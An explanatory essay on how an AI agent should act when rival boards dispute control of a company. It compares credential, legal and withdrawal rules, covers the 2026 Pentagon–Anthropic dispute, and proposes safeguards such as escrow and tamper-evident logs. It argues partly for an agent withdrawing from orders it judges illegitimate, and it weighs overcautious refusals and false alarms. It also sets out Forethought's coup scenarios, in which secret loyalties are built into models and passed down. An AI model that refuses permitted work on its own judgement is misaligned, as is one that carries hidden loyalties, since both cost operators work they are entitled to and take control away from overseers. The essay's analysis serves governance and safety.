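| Pay the $3 million payroll | 0.06 | 0.5 | Any value |
| Buy $2 million of coal at slightly above the market price | 0.1 | 1.5 | Any value |
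| Pay A's directors a $200,000 bonus | 0.2 | 0.001 | 99.5% |

The bonus has the strictest threshold, even though only the payroll and coal are smaller losses, because making the directors wait for it costs the company almost nothing. The threshold depends on the ratio of D to L, not on the size of the payment.

The formula doesn't provide p, and nobody has a reliable way to measure it. The decision about the $25 million doesn't require much precision, though, because anyone who puts A's chances between 10% and 95% should wait.

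The formula also counts the full cost of delay even if A is a usurper, in which case the delay may have helped the company. If D counts only when A is entitled, the agent should obey if p is above L/(L + D). For a two-week wait this hardly changes the threshold, which rises from 98.40% to 98.43%. But suppose the delay costs $0.2 million a week and the court will take 125 weeks. D is then $25 million, and under the first formula the agent should obey A even if A is certainly a usurper, which is absurd. The second formula puts the threshold at 50%, so the agent would follow whichever board was more likely to be right. The second formula is therefore better for long waits. But under both, the threshold for obeying A falls as the expected delay grows, which gives A a reason to prolong the case.

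Other simplifications are harder to fix. The agent usually has more choices than obeying or waiting, such as paying part of the sum or asking the bank to pay it into court. Dollars are also a poor measure of the harm from a power cut at a hospital. The calculation also treats the order as a one-off, although both boards will learn from the agent's response. If the agent pauses whenever p falls slightly, they will have good reason to try to lower p.

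### Objections to waiting

**Inaction favours whoever already holds power.** Waiting mostly helps Board A, which keeps its offices, passwords and salaries until the court rules, although holding the $25 million gives Board B exactly what it asked for. In Westech, the order in effect left Salamone and his fellow incumbent in place, even though they owned no shares in the company and were refusing to attend board meetings. Noble remarked that one might wonder how they hoped to keep the majority shareholder out.

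The best reply is to make the pause restrict the incumbent too. If A cannot sign long contracts, sell assets or change anyone's access, it gains less by stalling. It should also be barred from spending the company's money on its own lawyers unless B's lawyers get the same. A pause can even hurt the stronger side, as when Maduro ran Venezuela for years after 2019 without getting the gold. But A would still gain something, because its arrangements become harder to undo each month it stays. The reply therefore works much better for a dispute that a court can settle in weeks than for one like Venezuela's.

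**A baseless claim could halt the agent.** The formula gives some protection, because weak evidence, such as an email from a self-described new board, should barely change p. Suppose that before anyone complains, the odds that the existing board is the rightful one are 999 to 1, so p is 99.9%. If such an email is three times as likely when the shareholders have removed the board as when they haven't, the odds fall to 333 to 1 and p to 99.7%. The agent should still send the $25 million. If the evidence is instead a signed vote count from an independent scrutineer, and that is 900 times as likely after a removal, p falls from 99.9% to about 53%, and the agent should wait.

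This protection fails when a delay costs little. If waiting would cost only $50,000, the $25 million transfer needs p above 99.8%, and one email would be enough to stop it. A claim should therefore pause an order only if it identifies the vote, appointment or ruling it relies on and includes at least one record from someone the claimant does not control, such as a scrutineer or a court. A hundred emails should count no more than one, since one person could have sent them all. The pause should also end unless the claimant goes to court within a fixed time, perhaps 14 days, which is how long English claimants are given to state their grounds.

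Board B's claim would meet this threshold because it has the scrutineer's count. The threshold should be higher for broader pauses. English courts require only an arguable claim before relieving a stakeholder of responsibility for one disputed sum, while Delaware courts require a reasonable likelihood of success before restricting how a company does business. Some claims that meet the threshold will still fail, but a court can sometimes dispose of them easily. In *Benjamin Nazarian, et al. v. Khosrow (Jack) Sassouni, et al* (2025), a suit over a company's directors, Vice Chancellor Cook began a letter by writing that this was not one of the difficult and close questions he had to decide.

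Courts can also make claimants risk some money. In *Aaron Leon, et al. v. Patrick Orlando*, Vice Chancellor Will (2024) dealt with a dispute over who managed a company that owned shares in another business. A status quo order stopped the company from transferring the shares, and their price might fall in the meantime. Will required the claimant who wanted the order to post a bond, which would help cover the other side's losses if the order proved wrong. According to the law firm Morris James (2024), she set the bond at 10% of the potential loss because the claimant might not have been able to afford the full amount.

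The right size for the bond is debatable. In June 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery (2026) repeated the principle that judges should "err on the high side", because a party wrongly restrained can recover nothing beyond the bond, while a claimant who posted too much gets the excess back. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware’s Revised DGCL § 144* (2026) warns that a bond can shut out a claimant who cannot pay, and notes that the court may set a nominal one. At the power company, a bond of 10% of the $0.4 million delay cost would be $40,000, which would discourage a prankster but should be affordable for a group that won 58% of the votes. A much larger bond would be unfair if B is the rightful board, because A would be keeping B from the company's own money.

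**Some omissions do irreversible harm.** While the Bank of England withheld the gold, Venezuela could not spend it on the pandemic or on the survivors of the earthquakes, and a court order now cannot change that. Releasing it could have done lasting harm too, since nobody knows how much either side would have spent on the victims. The Bank's legal neutrality did not make its refusal harmless, and neutrality does not make it harmless for an AI agent to wait.

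The agent should compare what each choice would make impossible to undo. Suppose a transformer that powers a hospital is failing. Board A orders a $600,000 replacement, and Board B objects because the supplier belongs to a relative of A's chairman. If another supplier can deliver in time, the agent should use that one. Otherwise, it should buy the transformer Board A ordered and record B's objection, because a power cut could kill patients, while a court can later order a director to repay an inflated price.

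The agent should do only what the emergency requires, which here means buying one transformer without signing a long maintenance contract. For larger sums, a court could release part of the money to a body both sides trust, for a purpose both accept, and hold the rest until it decides who is entitled to it.

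## Whether the AI should judge the dispute itself

Whether the agent should send Board A's $25 million depends on how likely it is that A is still the rightful board. The operator would normally make that estimate, but here the operator is the company, and two boards claim to speak for it. Until a court rules, the agent's behaviour depends on how its developer trained it and what the company told it before the dispute. A developer who trains agents to obey whoever has the password has already decided such disputes in that party's favour.

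### Three designs

Under what might be called the credential rule, the agent obeys whoever holds the highest position it can verify, and leaves people to decide who should hold that position. A bank's payment software already does this when it checks the finance director's login but not whether the shareholders validly elected the board that appointed the director, and few customers would want it to investigate that. People can predict what such an agent will do, and a stranger cannot stop it by claiming there has been a coup. Responsibility is clear because a named person gave each order. If the wrong board has the credentials, a court can order it to hand them over. OpenAI's chain of command is close to this rule because the model starts from the role label on each message, although OpenAI also wants its models to operate within applicable law.

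The legal rule adds a limit that no principal can remove. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that an agent should be loyal to its principal only within the law and should refuse illegal orders. The paper concerns agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, especially in high-stakes uses such as government. These agents would follow a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so future agents should be able to find the relevant law, keep up with changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few statutes into code.

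They also propose that the law impose duties on the agent itself. The usual alternative is to hold the people behind the agent liable for the harm it does, but this is a weak deterrent in government, where immunity often protects both officials and the state.

Under the legal rule, the agent doesn't have to apply its developer's private idea of justice. Kolt and colleagues call compliance with law a "lower bound", a minimum to which developers can add other safeguards. The rule works very well at the power company once a court has ruled. If the court declares on Thursday that B is the board, the agent obeys B that day, even though A still has the password. Before the ruling, the agent has the much harder task of predicting whether the court will find that the missing notices invalidated the vote.

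Under the withdrawal rule, the agent judges whether someone has usurped authority over it and, if so, stops helping without resisting. Anthropic asks this of its model, Claude. If the agent concluded that Board A was a usurper, it would decline A's transfer, but it would not lock A out, move the money to B, lie to A or try to stop A from switching it off.

Myanmar's ambassador to the UN similarly refused to serve the junta, but he went well beyond withdrawal by keeping his seat and campaigning against it. The ban on resisting keeps the agent's mistakes correctable. If the agent wrongly withdraws from the rightful board, the directors can make the payments by hand or install different software, whereas they may have no quick way to regain control if it wrongly locks them out.

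The three rules would handle events at the power company differently:

| Event | Credential rule | Legal rule | Withdrawal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A orders the payroll | Pays | Pays | Pays, if it withdraws only from doubtful orders |
| A orders the $25 million transfer before any ruling | Sends it | Sends it, unless the agent reads the law as favouring B | Holds it, if the agent concludes that the vote removed A |
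| A court declares B the board, but A keeps the password | Obeys A | Obeys B | Stops helping A |
| Outsiders forge the records of a vote that never took place | Obeys A, correctly | Obeys A, unless the forgery fools it | Stops helping A, if the forgery fools it |
| A bribes a judge, who rules for A | Obeys A | Obeys A | Stops helping A, if it discovers the bribe |

The court order is the worst case for the credential rule, because by then anyone can look up who is entitled to give instructions.

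### Coups that need fewer people

Much of the debate comes from a fear that leaders will no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials who might refuse to help them seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check.

A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone could also give AI systems a secret loyalty that testers fail to find. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is most likely to do this, by telling the company's AI workforce to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would pass it on to later ones, and eventually to systems that an army buys. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, hack into military robots or find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards.

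These forecasts are supported by scenarios, not by actual coups. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the danger required AI far more capable than existed then. Its estimate that one AI company might run between one and ten billion copies by 2030 assumes systems as efficient as the human brain. The basic mechanism requires much less capability, since Board A can already try to move $25 million without asking a clerk.

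An agent that follows the credential rule is the obedient worker such a leader would want. The legal rule is better, but two of Forethought's scenarios show how it could fail. In one, an army buys robots that their makers have trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. In the other, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers reject the limits as bad for productivity. The system would then insert a secret loyalty into the next model if told to, provided no law forbade it.

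The withdrawal rule most directly addresses the loss of human refusal, because it gives the software a way to refuse. But an agent with a secret loyalty would only pretend to follow the rule, and a leader with private access to a model could use a version without it. Forethought therefore also recommends audits for hidden loyalties, security strong enough to stop the company's own executives, and buying military AI from several suppliers. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but argues that some people will consider a coup only if they see a clear opportunity.

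### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, fought over whether a supplier could rule out certain military uses of AI. Nobody disputed that Donald Trump was president or that Pete Hegseth ran the Pentagon.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

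On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label the same day and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

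The Pentagon's case rests on accountability. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint answer for military decisions, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official complained that the two prohibited categories had a large grey area, and that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses or have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had told the Pentagon that officials would have to call in real time for permission to cross one of the limits. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) accepted that a company may decline the government's business, but argued that it cannot embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto over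 lawful operations.

Anthropic replied that the military makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the limits came from knowing how its models fail. He said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI had changed surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

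Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. She held that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. The government had first claimed that Anthropic might have a back door into deployed models. It later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and instead cited its lack of trust in the company. Lin also noted that the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

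Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the designation was a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal. He cited the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. The two rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes, but the judges disagreed about whether the government had retaliated.

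On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

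The Pentagon had used Claude to analyse intelligence through a system called Maven, but by early October it had switched to other models, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

Both sides have a good point. An army cannot plan around a supplier that might withhold consent during an operation, but "all lawful uses" is a weak limit where the law is older than the technology and the government is the first to interpret it. Anthropic's offer to help with a handover seems a reasonable response to both, since it let the company decline the work without stopping the Pentagon from finding someone else to do it.

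The dispute did not test the withdrawal rule, because Anthropic's limits were terms in a contract. The company could not enforce them technically, see what the Pentagon asked Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The withdrawal rule would be part of the model and could stop an operation without anyone at Anthropic knowing. That makes it a stronger safeguard than a contract, but also makes Katsas's worry more serious. There was a mild example in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners worked out a fix.

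Testing could make refusals less surprising. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already evaluate each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work, but a coup is rare and hard to imitate. At the May hearing, Katsas and his colleague Neomi Rao expressed doubts about the technology in general, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

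### How an AI differs from a court

Whoever controls an AI's training can come close to making it sincerely change its mind overnight. A new ruler can dismiss a human judge but cannot do this to them. Retraining weakens the withdrawal rule most, because an agent that does not resist a usurper will also let the usurper retrain it. The legal rule is vulnerable too, since training can remove a habit of obeying the law. The credential rule is no worse off, because the agent would have obeyed the usurper anyway.

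Retraining does take time and access. According to the evidence before Lin, a deployed Claude model does not change, and altering its behaviour means training a new model to replace it. A usurper could do that after taking over the developer, but not after seizing only a customer's account. A usurper could also buy a different model. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and the Pentagon replaced Claude in a little over seven months. If only one developer adopts the withdrawal rule, the rule may therefore delay a determined government by months but probably won't stop it.

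Courts also have a hierarchy that ends in one final answer, whereas two rival boards could each run a copy of the same agent. Suppose Board B restores the agent from a backup and makes itself administrator. Board A's copy orders coal from the usual supplier and Board B's copy cancels the order, though both are following the credential rule correctly. The rule was attractive mainly because everyone could predict whom the agent would obey, but here the supplier receives conflicting instructions. The legal rule works better after a judgment, because both copies should obey the same court.

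Judges normally hear both sides and can order them to produce documents. In the Somali rice case, a judge who had heard only one side nearly released $2 million before someone objected. If Board A filters the agent's email, the agent always hears only one side, and nobody can object. This severely weakens the withdrawal rule. It also weakens the legal rule whenever the agent has to predict a judgment. It has little effect on the credential rule, which requires no evidence about the vote.

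A judge's mistake usually affects one case, and a higher court can correct it. An AI model may make the same mistake everywhere at once. Suppose 1,000 power companies each use an AI agent, and a false rumour has a 2% chance of making any given agent withdraw wrongly. If the agents err independently, about 20 companies lose their agents, and rarely more than 30 do. If the agents all run the same model and always err together, there is a 2% chance that all 1,000 withdraw. The average is 20 either way, but a country can usually cope with trouble at 20 power companies and might not cope with it at all 1,000 on the same day.

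Shared errors weaken the withdrawal rule most because its mistakes interrupt services, but they affect the other rules too. A shared misreading of company law could lead thousands of agents to obey the wrong board, and a flaw in widely used login software could let thieves take control of them. In a real coup, though, uniform behaviour would help, because ten thousand agents that all refuse an illegal order are a stronger check than ten thousand clerks, most of whom might obey.

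### False stories and false alarms

The withdrawal rule makes baseless claims more damaging, because attackers could stop all of a rival's payments by convincing its agent that impostors had taken over the board.

Usurpations are rare, so even an accurate agent would usually be wrong when it suspected one. Suppose 100,000 companies use agents and usurpers seize ten of them in a year. The agents detect 95% of the seizures and wrongly suspect 0.1% of the legitimate boards at the other companies. On average, they would be right 9.5 times and wrong about 100 times, so fewer than one in eleven suspicions would be correct.

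Whether this is acceptable depends on what the agent does when it suspects a usurpation. If it only holds back one large transfer, and a wrongful delay costs $0.4 million, as at the power company, the false alarms cost $40 million a year. If each correct suspicion saves $25 million, the savings are nearly $240 million, so the agents are worth having. But if an agent stops all work and each stoppage costs $10 million, the false alarms cost about $1 billion a year.

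These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. If attackers' stories raised that rate from 0.1% to 1%, the held transfers would cost $400 million and the agents would do more harm than good. The calculation supports withdrawing from large, irreversible orders when the evidence is strong, but not abandoning a whole company on suspicion.

### Taking sides

An AI agent that judged the dispute itself would be taking part in politics, even if nobody could fool it. Suppose Venezuela's central bank had used such an agent in 2019, when Maduro and Guaidó both claimed the presidency. If the agent had stopped working for Maduro's board, it would have acted on one side's reading of the Venezuelan constitution, and its unelected developer would have imposed that reading on the country. Hegseth complained of "unelected tech executives" when Anthropic limited two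 uses of Claude, and that complaint would be much stronger against a company whose software decided who was president.

Defenders of the withdrawal rule can rightly answer that obedience is political too, since an agent that kept making the central bank's payments would have helped Maduro govern. But when an agent obeys, the person who gave the order is responsible for it, whereas an agent that withdraws applies a standard written by its developer, which the people affected may have no way to vote on or appeal against.

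Developers could reduce the problem by having an agent withdraw only in response to facts that take little political theory to judge, such as a stolen password or defiance of a court order. Such an agent would probably not have withdrawn from Maduro, who had claimed victory in a flawed election and had the support of Venezuela's highest court. This limit would leave the most divisive cases to people, which seems right even though some usurpers would benefit.

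The credential rule keeps the agent almost completely out of politics, but it also makes the agent obey anyone who steals the credentials. The usual reply is that companies should protect credentials and cancel stolen ones quickly, which works when someone above the thief can act. If a clerk takes the treasurer's password, the board can cancel it within the hour. But this fails against Board A, which controls the cancellations, and most seriously against a head of government who also commands the police. The rule is therefore reasonable for junior positions but dangerous at the top, where nobody else can cancel or replace the credentials.

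### When the law does not help

The legal rule works only if a usurper has not captured the courts. Niger's president dissolved the constitutional court that ruled against him, and Pakistan's Supreme Court approved a coup within weeks. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president demands AI systems that put presidential orders first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the courts give in to pressure and let the president go ahead.

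An agent that obeys every court order would serve anyone who had captured a court. To prevent this, the agent would have to decide which courts are captured, which is the kind of judgement the legal rule was supposed to avoid. O'Keefe and colleagues' emphasis on core constitutional and criminal law helps a little, because an agent can check an order to shoot protesters against the text of a constitution. It helps less if the captured court is the one that interprets that text.

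Honest courts may also defer to the executive. In April 2026 the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation of Anthropic, partly because it did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. In September the majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the defence secretary's responsibility. English courts defer to the Foreign Office for similar reasons. But this deference means an agent that relies on courts will get the least help when a leader invokes national security, which is also when an abuse of power may be hardest to recognise.

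Sometimes no law covers the case. For example, legislators may never have banned an agency from combining every public record about every citizen into one file, because they assumed it would take too many clerks. Kolt and colleagues accept that law will sometimes be an incomplete guide, and suggest that agents could use lawyers' methods, such as reasoning from earlier cases or a statute's purpose. These methods should work well on the power company's missing notices, which resemble many past disputes, but they are less dependable for a new kind of surveillance, on which careful lawyers may disagree.

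The laws of more than one jurisdiction may also apply. An agent could follow the law of the place where it acts, where its servers are, or where its developer or user is based, and Kolt and colleagues note that it is unclear who should choose. In the dispute over Venezuela's gold, that choice would have determined which board an agent at the central bank obeyed. The highest court in Caracas had declared Guaidó's board void, while the English courts gave effect to its appointment.

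The power company does not have these problems. Its dispute concerns one vote, the courts are independent, and company law has rules about missing notices. Until a judge rules, the agent should tell both boards and the court which orders it has declined and why. If the judge decides that A was the rightful board all along, the agent should send the $25 million.

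## What operators can settle before a dispute

The power company never told the agent what to do if two boards claimed authority. It could have settled this a year earlier, when no director knew who would win the next vote. Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support protections against AI-enabled coups if they consider the question without knowing what position they will hold. After the vote, each board will judge any proposed rule by whether it helps its own side.

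The administrator credentials alone must not be enough to change the arrangements, or Board A could cancel them on Monday night. The company could require 30 days' notice to shareholders before any change takes effect, and have its bank, as well as the agent, enforce the main limits. Similarly, changing a British company's constitution normally requires at least 75% of the votes cast.

### A rule of succession and someone to apply it

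A written rule of succession should tell the agent what event changes the board, what evidence of that event to accept, when the change takes effect, and who acts if someone contests it. The last item is easy to leave out because a list of successors seems complete without it. The US Constitution includes it for disputes over a president's fitness. If the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet declare the president unable to serve, and repeat the declaration after the president objects, the vice-president stays in charge while Congress takes up to 21 days to decide.

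The power company's rule might be that the board changes when an independent scrutineer signs a count showing a majority. If anyone files a written objection within seven days, neither board has full powers over the agent until a named arbiter rules. This rule governs only the agent and cannot change who the directors are in law, so a court might later find that the rightful board spent a few days with limited powers over it.

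The arbiter can be a court or a private arbitrator, and companies already name one or the other in most large contracts. The agent would hold the arbiter's public key so it could check that a ruling was genuine. Arbitration can be quick, and under the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's rules, an emergency arbitrator has five days to decide on temporary measures. But a Delaware company's charter and bylaws cannot stop shareholders from taking a dispute over the board to the state's courts, so the agent should treat an arbitrator's ruling as temporary and a court order as overriding it. The company should also name a substitute in case the arbitrator turns out to be connected to one of the boards.

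*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building dispute resolution into the networks that agents use. It draws on Kleros, an online service in which randomly chosen jurors vote on disputes. Rulings would come at machine speed and stay attached to an agent as it moved between platforms. That attachment would help if Board B restored the agent from a backup, because the ruling would apply to the copy too. Speed would help less in this case, because someone still has to question the people who prepared the mailing list.

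### Joint approval and escrow

In a bank mandate, a customer tells its bank whose signatures to accept. Many companies require two signatures for payments above a certain amount, so that one dishonest or careless person cannot empty the account. The power company could likewise require several people to approve before its agent makes any unusual payment above $5 million or does anything that is hard to reverse, such as deleting a director's access.

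If a payment needs approval from *k* of five approvers, then *k* corrupt approvers can send the money and 6 − *k* stubborn ones can block it. Raising *k* therefore makes theft harder but obstruction easier. The table assumes that each approver independently has a 10% chance of approving an improper payment and a 10% chance of refusing a proper one.

| Approvals needed | Refusals that block a payment | Chance that an improper payment goes through | Chance that a proper payment fails |
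|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% |

Requiring approval from three of five people is sensible if wrongly approving a payment and wrongly blocking one are about equally harmful. The board could appoint two approvers, and the staff, the lenders and the smaller shareholders could appoint one each. The board's two appointees then couldn't approve or block a payment by themselves. All five should stay in place during a dispute, so that neither rival board can replace them.

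The company should save these approvals for rare cases. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US government's standards agency, warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. A director who has approved fifty fuel invoices in one morning might well approve the $25 million transfer without reading it. Attackers already exploit this fatigue by sending login requests to someone's phone until the person accepts one.

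Escrow goes further by putting the money beyond either board's control. When one company buys another, the buyer often leaves part of the price with an escrow agent in case the seller has misdescribed the business. The agent releases it on joint written instructions or a final court judgment. Court-ordered custody gives similar protection, but only after someone has gone to court.

The power company could keep $25 million of its $40 million in a reserve at a second bank. Normally, three approvers could release it. During a dispute, the bank would need instructions from both boards or a court order. If the agreement requires a "final" judgment, release could take years, because "final" usually means that nobody can still appeal. The company could instead let the bank act on any court order that no higher court has suspended, at the risk that an appeal succeeds after the money has gone.

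### Keeping the company running

An operator can list the tasks that continue during a dispute so that the agent doesn't have to judge each order. American federal agencies write such lists for government shutdowns, when Congress has not approved their funding and only some of their staff may keep working. The power company's list could include payroll, taxes, insurance, and up to $2.5 million of coal a week from its usual suppliers. It should also allow urgent repairs of up to $1 million with one approver's consent, since nobody can predict which transformer will fail. The company would need to update the list every few months, or the agent might fail to pay new staff and keep paying people who had left.

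Credentials should expire when their holder's term ends, just as a hotel key card stops working at checkout whether or not the guest returns it. An outside firm acting as registrar could renew each board's signed credentials every day. If someone contested a vote, the registrar would give both rival boards limited credentials, enough to read the accounts, send messages and order anything on the list. Neither board could then lock out the other, and the company could still buy fuel.

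In an August post, NIST criticises long-lived keys because anyone who obtains a copy can use them. On September 15, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that software presents in place of a password. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), the guidelines cover how to issue, check and revoke tokens. Revocation is the most relevant part for the power company, since Board A kept its password too long rather than stealing it.

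Finally, the company needs records that neither board can alter. Medieval English clerks wrote certain land agreements three times on one sheet, cut the copies apart along wavy lines, gave one to each party and kept the third in the royal treasury. A forger could not easily change one copy without being detected, because it would no longer match the others.

A digital log can do the same with fingerprints, short codes that software computes from each entry and the fingerprint before it. If someone edits an old entry, its fingerprint changes and so does every later one. The bank and the registrar would each receive the newest fingerprint every hour, so they could detect later changes to any entry it covers. Fingerprints do not show that an entry was true or that the log is complete. To discourage gaps, the bank should refuse any payment order that is not already in the log.

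### What NIST and the White House ask for

NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative includes early-stage work on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to revoke its keys, make its logs tamper-proof and trace its actions back to a person's authorisation. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and in November a project to demonstrate solutions was still being planned.

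Booth and colleagues list existing standards that would suit several of the arrangements above. One automates creating and revoking identities across many systems, and another lets access rules change when a specified event occurs. Together they could remove a director's access soon after the registrar recorded a new board. However, none of the questions covers what to do when two parties each claim the right to record the change. The project focuses on agents inside a single enterprise and assumes that someone is in charge of it.

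An agent's identity does not show its authority, so industry groups are developing ways to verify agents and get human approval, according to McConvey (2026) in *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector*. These groups include GLEIF, which oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, and FIDO, which sets standards for logging in.

In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. They include preparing staff to respond, keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and checking controls before restarting, which would also be useful to the power company. But the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary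 told it to take. If the agent sends the $25 million, it does so on Board A's instructions. The transfer therefore falls outside the definition whether Board A is the operator's rightful board or a usurper, who would presumably count as an adversary.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, addresses authority over military and intelligence AI more directly. It defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". This is better than a rule based on credentials, because a general who seized a post would not be properly designated, even if the general had the passwords. But the memorandum does not name anyone to decide whether a designation was proper. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government,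 so a displaced commander could not sue under it.

The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI systems respect the chain of command. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use. Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that missions depend on, block its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. With limited exceptions, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. Identifying AI agents may also be difficult. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the government had no unified system for doing so across agencies.

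Stopping companies from disabling the AI addresses the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic, but it also removes a possible outside check if the leader is the usurper. Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and the memorandum's published text contains no such limit. The memorandum supports using several suppliers, as Forethought does, but its aim is to avoid dependence on one vendor.

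### The dispute again, day by day

Suppose the power company had adopted all six arrangements a year before the vote. It has $15 million in its everyday account and $25 million in the reserve.

On Monday at 6 p.m. the scrutineer signs the count, which gives Board B 58%. Board A objects at 9 p.m. because holders of 15 million shares received no notice. Under the rule of succession, the objection starts the dispute procedure, and the registrar replaces both boards' credentials with limited ones that night. Board A can no longer tell the agent to treat Board B's messages as fraud, and Board B cannot lock Board A out.

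On Tuesday morning A orders the agent to send $25 million abroad. The agent cannot release the reserve, and the second bank refuses because it has neither B's agreement nor a court order. A then orders 20 payments of $500,000 each from the everyday account, all to firms the company has never used. The agent declines because none are on the list. It records all the orders and tells B and the arbitrator about them. Without the reserve and the list, A might have succeeded with either attempt before B found a lawyer.

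On Wednesday the agent buys $2 million of coal from the usual supplier, as the list requires, although B would prefer a cheaper one. The arbitrator asks why the 15 million shares were missing. The log shows that they dropped off the mailing list 16 days before the meeting, when someone in the company secretary's office merged two files. A controls the servers but can no longer hide this. The log cannot show whether the person did it by mistake or on purpose, so the arbitrator questions them.

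On Friday the agent pays the $3 million payroll, which leaves $10 million in the everyday account. Neither board can use the staff's wages to pressure the other.

On Sunday the arbitrator finds that the omission was probably an accident, and rules that B may act as the board from Monday at 6 p.m. until a court decides. The agent checks the signature, and the registrar gives B full credentials. Because the ruling is temporary, the $25 million reserve stays locked and will still be there if B loses in court.

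The escrow and the list provided most of the protection. The bank enforced the escrow without relying on the agent, and the agent needed no legal judgement to apply the list. A smaller company that could not afford all six arrangements should start with these two. But if A was right and needed the $25 million for a genuine turbine contract, a two-week delay under these arrangements would cost the company the same $0.4 million in penalties as before.

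### Where the arrangements fail

The figures for five approvers assumed that each decides independently, but someone may bribe or threaten them as a group. If one threat or bribe had a 10% chance of winning over all five together, an improper payment would have a 10% chance of going through whether the company required two approvals or four. This is less likely if different groups appoint the approvers. A 48-hour wait between approval and payment would also help, provided both boards could see the request and go to court in time.

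A developer can override the operator by changing or withdrawing the model, and a cloud provider can do so by suspending the account. The Pentagon can demand contracts that forbid this, but a power company usually has to accept the provider's standard terms. The company can keep a second provider ready and leave a copy of the latest payroll file with its bank, so that people can pay the staff by hand if it loses access.

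Board A might also run its own copy of the agent without the restrictions. Chaffer and colleagues describe something similar as "identity shedding", in which an agent keeps its abilities but discards its record and liabilities. They propose attaching an agent's mandate and history to a credential that nobody can transfer. If the bank accepted orders only from an agent with that credential, A's copy could still give orders but could not move money.

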